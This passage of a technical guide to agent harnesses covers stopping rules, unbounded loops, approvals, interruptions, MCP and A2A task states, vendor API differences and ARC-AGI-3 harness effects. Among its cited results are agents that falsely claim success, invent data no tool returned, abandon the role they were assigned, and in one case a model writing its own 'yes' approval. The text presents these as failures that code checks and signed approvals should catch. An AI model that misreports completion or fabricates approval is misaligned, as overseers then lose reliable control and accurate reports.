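In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could call a model or tool forever. Their analysis program traced how one call could lead to another and looked for a limit that covered the whole path. It flagged 74 cases, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects.

| Kind of loop | Confirmed cases |
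|---|---|
| Retrying after an error | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 |
| Agents talking to each other | 14 |
| A workflow that returns to an earlier stage | 9 |
| Messages that restart the agent | 7 |
| Delegation, evaluation and similar loops | 5 |

In this study, an exit that depends on the model doesn't count as a limit. In one project, the loop would end only if the model stopped requesting web searches. The short sample loop in Anthropic's documentation also sets no maximum number of steps.

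A fix for empty replies can also create such a loop. When the model returned an empty reply, the code in an assistant published by NVIDIA added the user message "Respond with a real output." and called the model again. It set no limit on these attempts, and each one made the history longer and the next call more expensive. Code that follows the advice to send "Please continue" needs a limit for the same reason.

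A limit can also be in the wrong place. Suppose the shop caps its agent at 20 steps, but a second program reviews the result and restarts the agent whenever it finds a fault. Each run stays within 20 steps, but nothing limits the number of runs. Hou and colleagues therefore recommend limits on steps, retries, time and the size of the history, placed to cover every path back to the model.

The confirmed cases affect fewer than 1% of the projects, but the true share is probably higher. The program handled only Python code written with eight frameworks, and a review of other tools' findings turned up seven cases it had missed. The program also counted a framework's default limit as adequate. The study shows that these loops could run forever but doesn't measure how often they do.

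### A procedure for stopping

The safest approach is to treat the model's attempt to finish as a request that code can turn down. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) proposes a strict version, in which the agent submits a certificate of completion and ordinary code checks it against a description of the task and a record the agent can't change. A simpler version is enough for the kettle return:

1. Before the agent starts, list what must be true at the end, in terms that code can check. Here the shop needs an open return, a courier booking and an email sent after both.
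2. Read the stop reason of every response. Continue after tool calls and pauses, and handle refusals, cut-off output and empty replies separately.
3. When the model stops calling tools, run the checks. A question for the customer is an exception and should go to the customer.
4. If a check fails, tell the model exactly what is missing, in a message that names the harness as its source, and call the model again.
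5. If the model tries to finish three times in a row and the checks still fail, end the turn as failed and alert a person.
6. Limit the steps, time and cost of the whole turn, including retries and restarts.
7. Record why the turn ended: finished, waiting for the customer, blocked, failed or out of budget.

*Math Foundation Formalization Agent* (2026) describes a working system that uses much of this design. When the model stops calling tools, code checks the mathematical proof the model was writing. If the check fails, the model receives feedback, and the run ends as failed after three unsuccessful attempts in a row to finish. Any edit cancels the previous successful check, so the agent can't test one version and submit another. The shop should likewise check the booking again if the agent changes the return after making the booking.

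With this procedure, the early stop at the start of the section would look like this:

```
step 1    open_return: accepted
step 2    reply: "Next I'll book the courier."
check     return open: yes    courier: no    email: no
harness   "Not finished: no courier is booked for order 7315."
step 3    book_courier: accepted, Monday
step 4    email_customer: sent
step 5    reply: "We'll collect the kettle on Monday."
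check     return open: yes    courier: yes    email: yes
end       finished
```

The "blocked" ending matters because persistence isn't always useful. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) distinguishes between an agent that gives up before trying to recover and one that keeps going after the evidence shows it needs outside help. An agent should retry a booking that fails once, but if every courier has stopped serving the customer's area, it should report that and stop. It should do the same if the task turns out to be unnecessary, for example because someone has already opened the return.

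Code can confirm that the email went out after the booking, but not that the customer will understand it. The mathematics system also uses a model to judge part of its goal. Where no reliable check exists, the final record should show which conditions the harness verified and which only the agent reported as met.

| Failure | Sign in the log |
|---|---|
| A progress update ends the turn | The last message announces a next step, and no call follows |
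| An empty reply | `end_turn` with no content, often straight after a tool result with added text |
| A pause treated as the end | The last response has the stop reason `pause_turn` |
| A silent ending after a tool | The tool returned nothing, and the harness never called the model again |
| A missing or unreadable marker | A useful reply, then an ended session with steps still pending |
| A false claim of success | The closing message reports a change, but no successful call made it or the check fails |
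| False completion after losing a tool | A tool disappears from the request, and the next reply says the task is complete |
| Work after completion | All the checks would have passed at an earlier step, but more calls follow |
| A loop without a limit | The same call or retry message keeps returning while the input grows |
| A limit that cuts off good work | The step count equals the limit, and the last few steps made progress |

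## Handing the turn to a person or another agent

An agent sometimes has to stop before its task is done. A customer who writes "please sort out order 7315" may want a refund or a replacement, and the shop's records don't show which. The shop may also want a manager to approve each refund. In either case, the agent has to give up the turn, wait for an answer and then resume the task. The harness has to distinguish this pause from the end of the task and prevent any refund while the agent waits.

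| How the agent yields | How a harness can mistake it for completion | How the wait can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A question in plain text | The stop reason is `end_turn`, as it is for a finished task | The same response also contains a refund call, and the harness runs it |
| A question tool, such as `ask_customer` | The harness closes the session once it has delivered the question | The harness returns "sent" and calls the model again before the customer answers |
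| A request for approval | The model reports a refund that is still on hold | A setting approves the call automatically |

Code has trouble recognising a plain-text question. Searching for a question mark doesn't help much, because a finished reply may end with "Is there anything else?" and a real question may read "Let me know which you'd prefer." If the harness mistakes the question for a finished task, it closes the complaint. If it finds no refund in the shop's records and tells the model to continue, the model has to choose for the customer.

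A response can also contain both a question for the customer and a tool call that should have waited for the answer. For example, the model might write "Shall I refund the $38.00?" and then call the refund tool. The stop reason is then `tool_use`, so the harness runs the call, and the customer reads the question after the refund has been issued.

If the model asks questions through a tool, the harness can detect them. It can then reject any refund the model attempts in the same step as a question, and leave the question without a result until the customer replies. The model receives that reply as a tool result, so it may give a customer's instruction less weight than it would in a user message. Developers should test whether this happens, using replies that change the task, such as "a replacement, and send it to my office".

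The harness can hold every call to `refund_order` for approval, even if the model doesn't generate a request for it. But the harness's settings may then approve the call without involving a person. According to Vaughan (2026), the approval policy in Codex's command-line version determines whether a tool's request for input reaches the user or is approved automatically. The log should record which happened.

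### Separate tools for asking and finishing

In *ToolTurns*, Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) tested nine models in a setup with separate tools for asking the user a question (`message_user`) and giving a final answer (`finish`). Either call ends the agent's turn. The simulated user answers the question after `message_user` and makes a new request after `finish`.

The benchmark has 2,620 problems, each with a vague opening request and two follow-ups. In one problem, the user asks when "a big game" is coming up. The user has the Los Angeles Lakers basketball team and October in mind but doesn't mention either at first. The agent has to ask for these details, then find the date using some of the 48 operations available to it.

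| Model | Requests resolved | Dialogues with all three resolved | Opening request | Second follow-up | Dialogues with an answer outside `finish` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.6% | 39.8% | 74.7% | 68.6% | under 0.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 67.9% | 37.7% | 74.1% | 64.8% | under 0.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.5% | 36.4% | 73.5% | 63.5% | under 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.0% | 25.1% | 65.2% | 50.3% | 0.3% |
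| GPT-5.4-mini | 56.3% | 26.0% | 57.6% | 55.5% | 0.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 55.2% | 24.9% | 65.2% | 49.0% | 56.1% |

The last column counts dialogues in which the model wrote a final answer as plain text instead of calling `finish`. The software treated that text as a message to the user, so the request stayed open. In the basketball problem, gpt-oss-120b answered a question about the game's start time in plain text. The simulated user kept talking, first about a fan event, then about merchandise and food. The judge, another language model, compared the question about the start time with the agent's last answer, which was about food, and failed it.

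GPT-4o-mini had a related fault. It sometimes put answers into `message_user`, which also kept the request open, and it called that tool 3.05 times per dialogue, more than any other model. Separate tools make the model's intention visible to code, but the model still has to pick the right one. A harness can catch gpt-oss-120b's error by rejecting a plain-text reply and asking the model to choose a tool, up to a set number of attempts.

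A call to `finish` doesn't prove success either. The tool has an option for giving up, which gpt-oss-120b used in 12.4% of its `finish` calls and Claude Opus 4.8 in 0.1%. A harness that checked only the tool's name would record these as completed requests.

Asking the right question didn't guarantee a good answer. In the basketball problem, GPT-4o-mini guessed the league instead of asking, and reported an unrelated playoff game in July. gpt-oss-120b asked which sport and team the user meant, but then invented three October dates that no tool had returned.

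Gholami and colleagues didn't run a version without the two tools, so we can't tell from the results whether separating them helps. The tools' outputs came from a cache or a language model. The judge was a gpt-oss model, from the same family as one of the models being tested. Its verdicts on success agreed substantially with human verdicts (Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement).

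### Requests that arrive in pieces

The drawback of asking a clarifying question is that the model then has to combine the answer with a request it read earlier. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues split complete instructions into parts and revealed them one message at a time. Across six kinds of task, models performed 39% worse on average than when they received the whole instruction at once. They tended to guess the missing details, write a full answer too early and then rely on it even after the user supplied more information.

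Newer models still seem to have some of this trouble. All nine models tested in ToolTurns did worse on both follow-ups than on the opening request. By the second follow-up, the drop ranged from 2.1 points for GPT-5.4-mini, which started with the lowest score, to 16.2 points for gpt-oss-120b. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped 6.1 points.

A follow-up in ToolTurns is a new request, not a missing piece of the old one, so the two studies don't measure quite the same thing. The judge also saw only the tool results from the current request. In one case, Gemma 4 correctly repeated a wallet balance it had looked up earlier, and the judge called the figures fabricated. The answer may still have deserved to fail, because a newer lookup had returned an empty list and the model ignored the conflict. Gholami and colleagues don't know how much of the decline comes from the judge not seeing earlier results.

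An early guess is dangerous for a shop agent when the agent acts on it. If the agent assumes the customer wants a refund and issues it, it can't simply revise its answer when the customer later says, "I meant a replacement." Asking before the agent changes any records is easier than correcting the mistake afterward.

### What makes a "yes" an approval

Suppose the agent asks in a staff channel, "Can I refund the kettle in order 7315?", and the transcript shows the reply "yes". The reply doesn't establish whether a manager wrote it, what amount the manager had in mind, or whether the approval covers a second attempt tomorrow. The model may have written the reply itself, as Claude did with "Yes, please commit". If the harness lets the model interpret the reply, the answers to all these questions depend on the model's learned behaviour.

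A signed record tied to one call settles them in code. When the model writes the refund call, the harness holds it and shows the manager the tool's name and exact arguments. These should come from the call itself, since the model's summary could leave out the amount. If the manager agrees, an approval service outside the agent's control computes two values:

d = hash(tool name, arguments)
s = HMAC(k, approver, call identifier, d, expiry time)

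The hash d is a short fingerprint that changes if any argument changes. The signature s is a code that only someone with the secret key k can produce. Just before running the call, the harness has both values checked, along with the expiry time and whether anyone has already used the approval:

```
held       c2: refund_order, order 7315, amount 38.00
approval   manager 12, call c2, fingerprint d, expires 14:20
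check      c2: fingerprint matches, approval unused      run
check      c3: refund_order, order 7315, amount 83.00    reject
```

The agent can't produce a valid approval by writing persuasive text, because it doesn't have the key. It also can't use a real approval for a larger refund than the one approved.

*Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) sets out very similar checks for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. The tool runs on a server, and the client is the part of the harness that communicates with that server. When a tool needs more information, its server can send the client a string called `requestState`, which the client returns unchanged with that information.

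If that string affects what the server permits, the server must protect it with an HMAC or something similar and reject it if the check fails. The specification also recommends including the user's identity, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request. According to the specification, these measures don't stop someone from using the string twice, so a server that needs single use has to keep its own record. The shop needs such a record for its approval too, because otherwise the same approval could be used to pay out $38.00 repeatedly until 14:20.

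The fingerprint can also fail when the model writes the same call again after the approval and only the formatting changes, because a hash of the raw text will no longer match. The harness should hash the parsed values in a fixed order instead. Better still, it can keep the held call and run that copy, so the model never has to write it again.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the manager read the request carefully, or that a person was involved if the approval service lets software answer. MCP has the same gap. Its checks protect the server against altered state, but the client supplies the answer, so the server can't distinguish a user's click from a setting that always accepts. MCP's *Elicitation* (2026) says that clients "should" implement user approval controls, but doesn't require them to.

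The elicitation rules do help with ambiguous answers. MCP has three responses to a request for input:

| Response | What the person did | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|
| `accept` | Submitted the form or pressed "OK" | Run the held call, if the approval is valid |
| `decline` | Pressed "No" | Drop the call and tell the agent why |
| `cancel` | Closed the window without choosing | Keep the call on hold and ask again later |

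A harness that reduces these responses to yes and no will treat a closed window as a refusal or, much worse, as consent. Even `accept` doesn't always mean that the user has provided the information. MCP requires servers to collect passwords and payment credentials on a web page, outside the client. In that case, `accept` means only that the user agreed to open the page, so the server has to find out separately whether the user completed it.

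### When the customer interrupts

The customer may write again while the agent is working. Suppose the refund has started and an email is waiting to go out when the customer types, "Wait, I'd rather have a replacement." The harness has to decide what to do with both calls before the model can read the message.

| State of the call | What the harness should do | Result the model should read |
|---|---|---|
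| Not started | Hold back any write | "Not executed: the customer sent a new message" |
| Running, read-only | Let it finish or cancel it | The result, or "Cancelled, nothing changed" |
| Running, may already have changed something | Wait for it or look up the outcome | The real outcome, or "Outcome unknown, check first" |
| Finished | Leave it alone | The original result |

Here the email is not sent, and the refund probably goes through. The model can then explain that the money is already on its way and ask whether the customer wants to use it to buy another kettle. If the harness had deleted the refund call from the history when the message arrived, the model might also have sent a free replacement.

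It's usually best to deliver a typed message after the current step's results and before the model's next step. Delivering it sooner can break the required order of calls and results. If it waits until the turn ends, the agent could take dozens more steps on a task the customer no longer wants. Code can't reliably tell a correction from a passing remark such as "it's the blue one, by the way", so it's safest to hold any writes that haven't started whenever a message arrives and let the model reconsider them. A stop button has a fixed meaning, so the harness can act on it at once.

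A delayed reply can also appear to answer the wrong question. Suppose the agent asks a customer whether to email a receipt. While the customer is typing "yes", a stock check finishes, the harness calls the model again, and the agent asks whether to cancel the order. The "yes" arrives a second later and seems to approve the cancellation. The harness can avoid this by giving every question an identifier and attaching the reply to the question the customer had on screen.

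A request logged as "cancelled" may still have done some of its work. The Agent Client Protocol for coding agents gained a general way to cancel requests in June 2026. According to the Agent Client Protocol's *Request cancellation stabilized* (2026), the other side may reply to a cancelled request with an error or a valid partial result. If a cancelled search returns two of a customer's five orders, the harness has to label the list as incomplete, or the model may conclude that the customer has only two.

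Cancellation may also fail to reach work inside a tool. In Model Context Protocol's Ruby library, for example, a tool can ask the client's model to write something. If the tool runs as a local program connected through standard input and output, that request runs to completion even if the client has cancelled the tool call, according to the library's documentation.

Spoken agents have a harder version of this problem because they have to infer from sound when the customer has finished. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial voice systems released between December 2025 and February 2026 on customer-service tasks. The systems completed 31–51% of the tasks with clean audio and 26–38% with noise, varied accents and interruptions, while GPT-5 completed 85% in text. OpenAI's system scored 100% for responding and yielding when it should, but correctly ignored only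 6% of coughs, murmurs of "mm-hmm" and remarks meant for someone else. xAI's ignored 57% of them but cut in on the user 84 times per 100 turns. Instructions don't reliably fix this. *INSTRUCT-FD* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that the best of six systems followed instructions about turn-taking in 64.4% of cases, and none interrupted on cue more than 11.7% of the time. The study left out OpenAI's GPT-Realtime because its interface requires the user's side to signal interruptions explicitly. A shop that takes refund requests by phone should require a clearer approval than "mm-hmm".

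### When the other party is an agent

Suppose the shop's agent now arranges the kettle's collection with the courier's agent. Each reads the other's messages as input and replies. If the shop's agent began quoting the courier's prices as its own, a person would probably object, but another agent may continue without objecting.

In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) studied a failure in which an agent drops its assigned role and talks like its partner. They paired a customer's agent with a seller's agent to book hotels, buy cars or order supplies. The two agents had separate instructions, tools and goals, and shared only their messages. In one example, the customer's agent began to speak like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted without correcting the mix-up.

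The study covered 66 combinations of models and settings and more than 2,500 conversations. GPT-4o judged whether an agent had left its role, and agreed with human reviewers 91.1% of the time on a sample of 150 conversations.

| Model | Rate of echoing in the three sales settings |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73%, depending on the setting |
| GPT-4o | 17–58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% |
| GPT-5 | 2–10% |
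| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 11.5% and 9.1% on average |

The customer's agent echoed more often than the seller's. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest this is because training data contains more examples of models acting for a business than for a customer. That fits the evidence that models trained as assistants write the user's side of a conversation badly. Echoing was rarer in simulated medical consultations, where the roles of doctor and patient are more distinct, though Llama 3.1 8B still echoed in 30% of them.

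Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, where a turn is one agent's complete response to the other. About 93% of all runs ended in a completed deal, and the echoing rates come only from those runs, so ordinary success measures would miss it. An agent that has started to argue for the seller can still book a room, but it may not be one that its own customer would have chosen.

Models that reasoned echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for models that didn't, and the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. Prompting the customer's agent to represent only the customer helped some models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in 64–73% of conversations. Repeating the agent's identity every few turns disrupted the conversation.

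The best remedy was to make each response start with a field in which the agent states its role:

```
{"role": "customer booking a hotel room",
 "message": "Is there a cheaper room on the same night?"}
```

The environment passed only the message to the other agent. With this format, echoing fell to about 9% for the GPT and Claude Sonnet models. Shekkizhar and colleagues couldn't test Gemini this way because it didn't support tools and structured output together at the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rates, so the result isn't a fall from 70% to 9%. The models are also more than a year old, and the study doesn't show how often current ones echo.

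The role field probably works because the model reads its own statement of who it is just before it writes the message. But this is learned behaviour, and a model could write "customer" and then argue for the hotel. The shop can set firmer limits in code by having the harness reject any courier booking above $12 or outside the customer's chosen days. Those limits apply no matter whose language the agent has picked up.

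False information also lasts longer when no person checks it. The simulated user in ToolTurns was a language model that saw only the agent's messages. After gpt-oss-120b invented the basketball schedule, the simulated user accepted it and based both follow-up requests on a game listed in it. The shop's harness should check the courier's claims against a booking record and should never count the other agent's "approved" as a manager's approval. The exchange also needs a limit, like any other loop.

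### Pauses and endings in MCP and A2A

Software that passes work to another system needs a reliable way to tell whether that system is waiting for a response or has finished. MCP mainly covers how an agent uses tools. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes a protocol that lets independent agents cooperate without access to each other's internals. According to an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation, the caller gets a description of the other agent, a task identifier and a series of states, but not the agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

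| | MCP, version of July 28, 2026 | A2A, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Request for input | A result marked `input_required`, after which the client repeats the request with the answer | The task enters the state `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED` |
| Cancellation | The client closes the HTTP response or sends a notice, or calls `tasks/cancel` for a long-running task | The caller uses `CancelTask` |
| Ending | A result marked `complete`, or a task that is `completed`, `failed` or `cancelled` | The task is completed, failed, canceled or rejected |

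Older versions of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) let the server call back to the client in the middle of a request. In the July version, the server instead returns a result and the client retries the request, as MCP's *Multi-round-trip requests* describes. When the courier's booking tool needs a time slot, its server ends the request with an `input_required` result. The harness gets the answer and resends the original request with the slot and the `requestState` string attached. The server doesn't have to keep anything in memory while the customer decides, but it can't assume the client will retry.

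The retry can repeat work. If the booking tool charges $12 and then asks for a time slot, the retry may charge another $12. TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes guidance from the US National Security Agency that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP". A tool should therefore ask all its questions before it changes anything, or store an idempotency key with the charge.

An `input_required` result can request input from a person, text from the client's model, or both. The specification's example includes a form for the user and a text request for the model. The harness has to send each request to the right place. If it sent both to the model, the model would fill in the user's form.

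The Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an extension for longer jobs in which the server returns a task identifier and the client checks back for the result. If the client has declared support for tasks, the server decides whether to create one. If a task needs input, its status changes to `input_required` and the client sends the input with `tasks/update`.

According to the documentation for Model Context Protocol's C# library, the status `completed` includes tasks whose tool ran and returned an error, while `failed` covers only protocol errors. If the courier's tool returns an error because no van is available to collect the kettle, the task is still marked `completed`. The harness therefore has to read the result's error field as well as the status.

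The two ways of cancelling in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) also differ. Over HTTP, the specification requires the server to treat a closed connection as a cancellation, so the server can't tell a dropped network connection from a customer who has changed their mind. With a task, the server acknowledges `tasks/cancel` but, according to the MCP documentation, doesn't have to stop the work. In both cases, the harness should look up the booking before telling the customer that the courier has been cancelled.

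A2A separates pauses from endings more explicitly. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* classes a request for input as an interrupted state, and completion, failure and cancellation as terminal states. Subscribing to updates on a finished task through Google's interface returns an error, according to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*. Version 1.0 also has states for tasks that the agent has rejected and tasks waiting for authorisation, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. A harness written for only "working" and "completed" would have no correct way to handle either.

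Both protocols consist of rules that code has to check. MCP's specification distinguishes what an implementation "must" do from what it "should" do, but even a "must" has no effect if a carelessly written server doesn't follow it.

| Question | What MCP requires | What it leaves to the implementer |
|---|---|---|
| Can the client alter the server's saved state? | The server must reject altered state that affects permissions | The method of protection |
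| Can someone use an answer twice? | The server must prevent it where single use matters | The record of past use |
| Did a person answer? | The client must offer ways to decline and cancel | Whether a person sees the request at all |
| Does a retry repeat the action? | Nothing directly | Idempotency keys |
| Does cancelling a task stop the work? | The server acknowledges the request | Whether and when the work stops |

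A2A has the same problem of identifying who answered, with another agent in between. Google's definition of the input state refers to "additional user input", but the courier's agent is talking to the shop's agent and can't tell whether a person approved the reply. If the courier's agent asks the shop to accept a $12 collection fee, the shop's model could write "accepted" without telling anyone. The shop's harness should detect the state change, pause the task and send the fee to the manager as a separate approval request, with the amount and the courier's task identifier in the signed record.

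## Comparing vendor APIs and moving between them

MCP standardises how agents use tools, and A2A standardises how they communicate with each other, but no common standard covers the link between a harness and its model. Each vendor's API has its own rules for roles, message order and reasoning, so a harness written for one may fail on another. Some mistakes raise an error immediately, while others let the agent keep running but make it slower or less able to retain information.

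OpenAI has two such interfaces. The older one, Chat Completions, takes a list of messages much like the one in the kettle task. The Responses API instead takes a list of items, in which messages, tool calls and tool results are different kinds of item. OpenAI's *WebSocket events* describes the API's fields.

The table lists the main rules, with the documentation date at the top of each column. "Error" means the API or server rejects a request that breaks the rule. "Repaired" means software fixes the fault and continues, and "silent" means the request succeeds but the model may behave differently.

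| | Anthropic Messages API (late 2026) | OpenAI Responses API (late 2026) | Google Gemini API (August 2026) | Self-hosted open-weight model (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the history | The harness resends it. Edit before a thinking block: error or lost reasoning, depending on model and account | OpenAI stores it or the harness resends it. Reasoning left out: silent | The harness resends it. Signature missing from a call in the current turn: error on Gemini 3 | The harness resends it. Old reasoning removed by the template: silent |
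| Roles | `user`, `assistant`, and `system` on some models. System message in the wrong place: error | `system`, `developer`, `user`, `assistant` | `user`, `model`, and a separate system instruction | Whatever the chat template defines. System message mid-conversation: error in some servers |
| Where tool results go | In a user message. Other text before them: error | In separate `function_call_output` items | In `functionResponse` parts, usually in a user message | Usually in a tool message. Unknown identifier: repaired by Gemma 4's template |
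| Order of parallel results | All in the next message. Missing result: error. Results in several messages: silent | Each result carries the `call_id` of its call | All the calls, then all the results. Interleaved: error | Depends on the template |
| How a turn ends | Stop reason `end_turn` | A reply with no tool call. `phase` marks it as final. Label left out of the history: silent | A reply with no function call | An end token. Token missing from the server's stop list: silent |
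| Forcing a tool call | `tool_choice` set to `any` or one tool. Fable 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5: error | `tool_choice` set to `required` | Mode `ANY` (2025) | Constrained decoding, if the server supports it |

### Stored and resent history

With the Responses API, a harness can keep the conversation history on OpenAI's servers. It sends a conversation identifier with the customer's new message, and the API puts the stored items before that message. When the response is complete, the API adds the new input and output to the stored conversation. A harness can also resend the full history each time and ask for the reasoning in encrypted form, which suits organisations that don't let OpenAI keep their data.

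Stored history prevents several of the faults described in earlier sections. The harness can't lose a reasoning block or rebuild an old call with different spacing, because it never handles them. But a developer who is used to resending the history may send all of it along with the identifier. The model would then read the complaint about order 7315 twice, and the log of each request would look normal.

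History stored by the vendor is also harder to move. An OpenAI conversation identifier doesn't work with Google's or Anthropic's API, so a shop that wants to be able to switch has to keep its own copy of every item. It needs that copy anyway to investigate disputed refunds.

### Moving the refund from Anthropic to Google

Suppose the shop's agent runs on Claude, and Anthropic's service goes down just after the lookup of order 7315. The harness now wants Gemini to finish the job. It has to convert the history like this:

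```
Anthropic                          Google
system prompt                      system instruction
customer's complaint               customer's complaint
thinking block with signature      no equivalent
tool_use, id c1, order 7315        functionCall, order 7315,
                                     with a placeholder signature
tool_result for c1, paid 38.00     functionResponse, paid 38.00
```

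Only Anthropic's servers can decrypt Claude's thinking, so the harness has to leave it out of the conversation it sends to Gemini. Gemini receives the lookup and its result, but not what Claude concluded from them. If the record shows an earlier $10.00 refund, Gemini has to detect it without Claude's reasoning.

Claude's lookup also has no thought signature, so the harness has to add Google's placeholder, `skip_thought_signature_validator`. Google checks signatures only in the current turn, so if the harness can let Claude finish the turn and switch when the customer next writes, it doesn't need the placeholder. Waiting also avoids discarding a plan halfway through a refund.

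Some details don't carry over exactly between APIs. Anthropic's tool results have an identifier and an error flag, while the results in Google's native examples have only the tool's name and a response object. The harness can describe an error inside that object, but the missing identifier matters more when the model calls one tool twice. In Google's example of weather lookups for Paris and London, the two results have the same name and differ only in temperature. Only their order links each one to its city, so a harness that returned results as they finished could match them to the wrong cities.

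The weather example also shows how easily a rebuilt history can differ from the original. Gemini's call has an argument named `location`, but the history in the next request names it `city`. Google's instructions at that point are to return the signature "exactly as received".

OpenAI's Responses API has a `phase` field that labels each assistant message as `commentary` or `final_answer`, which could separate "Next I'll book the courier" from a finished reply. OpenAI tells developers to send the label back on every assistant message, because dropping it can degrade performance in models from GPT-5.3-Codex onwards. Claude's messages have no such field. A harness could label text that came with a tool call as commentary and the last reply of each turn as final, but it would be guessing at labels the model never gave.

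If the conversation later returns to Claude, Anthropic says to add the other vendor's turn at the end, as text and tool calls, so that Claude's earlier thinking stays valid. This works only if the harness still has the original thinking blocks, and converting the stored history to Google's format would permanently lose them. The harness should therefore store each message as the vendor returned it and convert a copy for each request.

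The same goes for switching between Claude models. When a conversation moves from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 and back, Fable 5.1 can read its earlier thinking again unless the developer has deleted it.

### What gateways lose

A gateway is a program that lets a harness reach several vendors' models through one format, often the Chat Completions format. Anything that format can't represent may be lost.

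HelixML's *Adding support for Gemini thought signatures* (2026) describes such a loss. HelixML's platform converted Gemini's responses to the Chat Completions format, which has no standard field for a thought signature, and the conversion silently dropped it. Gemini could call a tool, but when the platform sent back the result, Google returned a 400 error. According to HelixML, Gemini 2.5 accepts requests with a missing signature but gives worse answers, while Gemini 3 rejects them. However, the bug report that led to the fix was about Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had stopped working with tools altogether.

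The fix keeps each signature in a separate store, under its call ID, and reattaches it before the next request to Google. HelixML's published code keeps this store in memory, as a map. If the gateway restarts during a refund, or another copy of it handles the next request, the signature will be missing and the error should come back. Keeping the signatures in a shared database would prevent that.

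Google's version of the Chat Completions format puts the signature in an added field named `extra_content`, so a gateway that copies only the standard fields will lose it. When Gemini streams a reply without a tool call, the signature may arrive attached to an empty piece of text, which a gateway might reasonably delete. Google also warns against merging a part that has a signature with one that doesn't.

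Google's ordering rule catches another kind of tidy code, which stores each call beside its result:

```
Accepted    call 1 + signature, call 2, result 1, result 2
Rejected    call 1 + signature, result 1, call 2, result 2
```

This rule may explain some of the failures in *Inconsistent thought_signature generation in parallel function calls*, a January 2026 thread on Google's developer forum. A user asked Gemini 3 Flash for several calls at once, got errors about missing signatures and concluded that Google was omitting them unpredictably. Google's documentation says that only the first parallel call has a signature. One request failed on the third call, in block 6 of the history, and another failed on the second call, in block 4. We would expect that spacing if the harness had put a result after each call, which would make every later call look like the start of a new step.

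Interleaving probably isn't the whole explanation. Another user got the same error with Gemini 3 Pro after returning the model's message unchanged, and a later reply said Google seemed to have reproduced the problem.

Gateways also translate settings. LiteLLM, a gateway that supports many vendors, converts OpenAI's `tool_choice: "required"` to Anthropic's `any`. That worked with Claude Fable 5, but Fable 5.1 rejects forced tool calls, so the same request now fails. A gateway could hide the problem by changing `required` to `auto`, but the agent would no longer be guaranteed to call `log_complaint`, and the shop might not notice missed calls for weeks.

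System messages that arrive partway through a conversation are hard to convert for similar reasons. Suppose the shop lowers its refund limit at noon, and the conversation then moves to a model that accepts system messages only at the start. A gateway that relabels the notice as a user message gives it no more authority than the customer's messages. HelixML's conversion moves system messages into Gemini's system instruction, which keeps their authority but loses their place in the conversation. The new limit may then seem to have applied from the start, or to contradict the old one.

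For Claude models that don't accept these messages, Anthropic advises leaving them out of the request but keeping them in the stored history. That avoids an error when the conversation returns to a model that does accept them. Meanwhile, the agent doesn't receive the new limit, so the harness has to enforce it or put it elsewhere in the request.

### One model, two ARC-AGI-3 scores

Losing reasoning between requests can have a large effect even when nothing raises an error. The clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the model must discover by playing.

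OpenAI's models did unexpectedly badly on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and cut the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cuts with compaction, which summarises a long history. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

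ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, may now report results from two harnesses. The standard one gives every vendor's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the vendor. For OpenAI, these preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs (to the nearest $100) from September 2026 on games that aren't public:

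| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

With the adapter on and reasoning off, Astra scored higher than it did in the standard harness at maximum effort, and the run cost less. The adapter raised the score without reasoning by 61.5 points. A model with reasoning switched off should have little reasoning to preserve, so much of that gain probably comes from keeping a fuller record of the game. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so the small differences between the adapter scores mean little.

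Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% in the standard harness. The general differences between the two setups are public, as is ARC Prize's testing code, but the content of the preserved reasoning is hidden even from ARC Prize. The two scores don't show how much of the 29.7-point gap comes from that reasoning and how much from compaction.

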